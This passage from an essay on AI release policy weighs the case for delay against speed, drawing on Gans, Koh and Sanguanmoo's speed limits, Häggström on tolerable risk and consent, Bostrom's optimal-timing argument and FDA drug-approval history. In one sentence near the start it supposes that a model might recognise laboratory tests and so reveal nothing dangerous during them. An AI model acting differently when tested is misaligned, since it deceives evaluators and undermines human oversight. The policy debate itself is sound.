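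The case for caution best fits help with biological weapons, because specialists can measure a model's ability to help without public use, and nobody can undo an epidemic. Gans's case better fits emotional dependence on chatbots and the effects of thousands of agents working together, since these appear mainly in use and a lab can change a hosted model. Hacking falls in between, because testers can measure the ability and defenders can use a head start, but nobody can make leaked medical records private again. Loss of control over an AI system is the hardest case, because the harm might be permanent and laboratory tests might reveal nothing if the model recognises them.

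Gans assumes that learning is proportional to use, which favours wide release more than it should. Under that assumption, a trial with 1% of the public yields only 1% of the knowledge. But if a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 100,000 each week, a trial with a million people would produce about ten cases a week. That would be enough to reveal the problem if the developer were looking for it, which OpenAI was not doing in its trial of the GPT-4o update.

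Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning and assume that nobody can reverse an expansion. They recommend a speed limit, a cap on how far a developer may expand a technology in each period, which a regulator revises as evidence comes in. This cap gives the best guaranteed result even if the regulator doesn't know how fast the developer learns or how little it cares about others. In their model, a developer that goes slower than the cap does no harm, because it keeps open the option of stopping. This resembles a staged release in which a regulator, not the lab, decides when to move to the next stage.

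### Tolerable risk and consent

All these models weigh one person's loss against another's gain. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, objects that labs have no right to take some risks. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing the driver, the passenger and two members of the passenger's family. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5. He finds Altman's duty of restraint even greater, because Altman couldn't know the probability of disaster, was risking everyone's lives, and had asked hardly any of them.

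No activity is completely safe, so Häggström accepts that some risk must be tolerable. A release with a one in a million chance of killing all 8 billion people would kill 8,000 on average, but he doubts that anyone should rely on such a calculation when the probability is tiny and the loss enormous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept for the sake of advanced AI, and puts his own at 2%. Häggström doesn't state his, but he judges the present risk to be above 10% and thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model.

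He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately. If every new model had an independent 2% chance of ending humanity, the total risk would pass 50% after 35 releases. To keep the total at 2%, each of the 35 could carry a risk of only about 0.06%. But the risks are not independent. If one model turns out to be safe, a slightly more capable one probably is too, so most of the danger lies in the largest jumps in ability. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 without a catastrophe, but that is little evidence of whether the risk had been 1% or nearly zero.

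Consent is harder to apply to AI than in the taxi example. Häggström concedes that if every person on Earth had a veto, nobody could ever build anything that affects many people. He therefore asks for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

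Defenders of the labs can reply that the public has no vote on releases, and that withholding a model also affects people who haven't agreed to that decision, including patients the model might have helped. The first reply is the stronger one for ordinary releases, since the public can't vote on a new model every few weeks. But elected representatives could set a safety standard for an agency to apply, as they do for aircraft. On this reading, the argument from consent supports a legal limit on risk, which neither California nor the EU has set. Without a limit, the lab most willing to take risks determines the risk for everyone, much as in the unilateralist's curse.

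Häggström also rejects the excuse that someone else will build the technology anyway. He thinks this argument helps explain the companies' actions but does not justify them.

### The strongest case against delay

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. Refusing the operation isn't safe, because the disease will kill the patient anyway. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing.

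In his simplest calculation, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. The result is very sensitive to the size of the gain. If successful AI added only 20 years, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

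Bostrom then assumes that the risk falls as safety research advances. In that case, the best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high. A long wait is unnecessary if research reduces the risk very quickly, and it achieves little if progress is very slow. The old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait further. He also says a pause could backfire by moving development to less scrupulous groups or into military secrecy, or by coming so early that it achieves nothing and convinces people that later pauses are pointless too.

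But in many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before using it widely, because researchers learn fastest once they have the finished system to study. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and he recommends using test results to decide when the pause ends. The best-known recent argument for hurrying therefore supports an extended safety process before wide release, which is when critics of the labs want one.

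In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström replies that Bostrom counts only the life expectancy of people alive now, while most people also care about future generations. He doubts that many would accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance to live to 1,000. He is particularly shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent. In a forum discussion, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that his paper's viewpoint was one element of a fuller view and deserved study by itself, though he would not endorse it overall.

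Some advocates of caution accept that delay leads to deaths. *The costs of caution* puts the number of deaths at about 150,000 a day. Its author hopes advanced AI will come soon enough to help grandparents in their nineties, but still wants developers to slow down because nobody could recover from the worst outcome. One commenter wrote that some people might board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing if it were flying to a utopia, but that AI development forces everyone to board.

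These arguments concern superintelligence, and their death counts don't carry over to ordinary releases, because delaying one model rarely delays a cure by as long. Holding back a model for four weeks would lead to 28,000 deaths if it delayed a cure for a disease that kills 1,000 people a day by the full four weeks. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) discusses an Anthropic model that might help researchers design drugs ten times faster. AI does much less to speed up proving that a drug works in patients, which takes up much of the 10 to 15 years of development. A lab can also give vetted scientists access to a model before releasing it to the public, as Anthropic has done.

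### The comparison with drug approval

Opponents of delay often point to the US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines can be sold. When a regulator approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified and the regulator gets the blame. Patients who die waiting for a good drug to be approved mostly go unnoticed, so the regulator has an incentive to be too careful.

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The median review time fell from 26.6 months before the law to 9.9 months after a further law in 2012, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved in this period and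 later withdrew as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000 years, so by these estimates the old delays did more harm than good.

A single drug could reverse that conclusion, because the estimate of harm relied on voluntary reports of side effects, which miss most cases. In 2005 David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated from patients' records that the painkiller Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% of these cases were fatal and each person who died lost 16 years of life, Vioxx alone caused the loss of more than 600,000 years. It isn't clear that a slower review would have kept it off the market. But years of small gains from speed can't make up for one mistake of that size, and the worst mistakes with AI could be much larger.

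The benefits of speed are also concentrated. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers about 179,000 older Americans who received cancer drugs before trials had confirmed that they worked. Early access gained them about 76,000 years of life, but three of the 90 approvals accounted for 68% of the gain. More than half of the patients received treatments that had not been shown to extend life. If the benefits of AI are similarly uneven, a lab could give early access to the few groups with urgent uses and take longer over the general release, while keeping much of the benefit of speed.

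AI releases also differ from drug approvals in ways that favour caution. A drug mainly endangers the patient who takes it, usually after a doctor has explained the risks, whereas a model can harm people who have never used it. Critics of slow drug approval are also objecting to reviews that take most of a year and follow years of clinical trials, while some outside testers of AI models get days. Shortening drug review from two years to ten months may save lives, but that doesn't show that a lab should shorten its testing from six weeks to one.

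The FDA used fees from drug companies to pay for more reviewers, so its faster reviews didn't come simply from looking less carefully. An AI lab could likewise pay for more testers.
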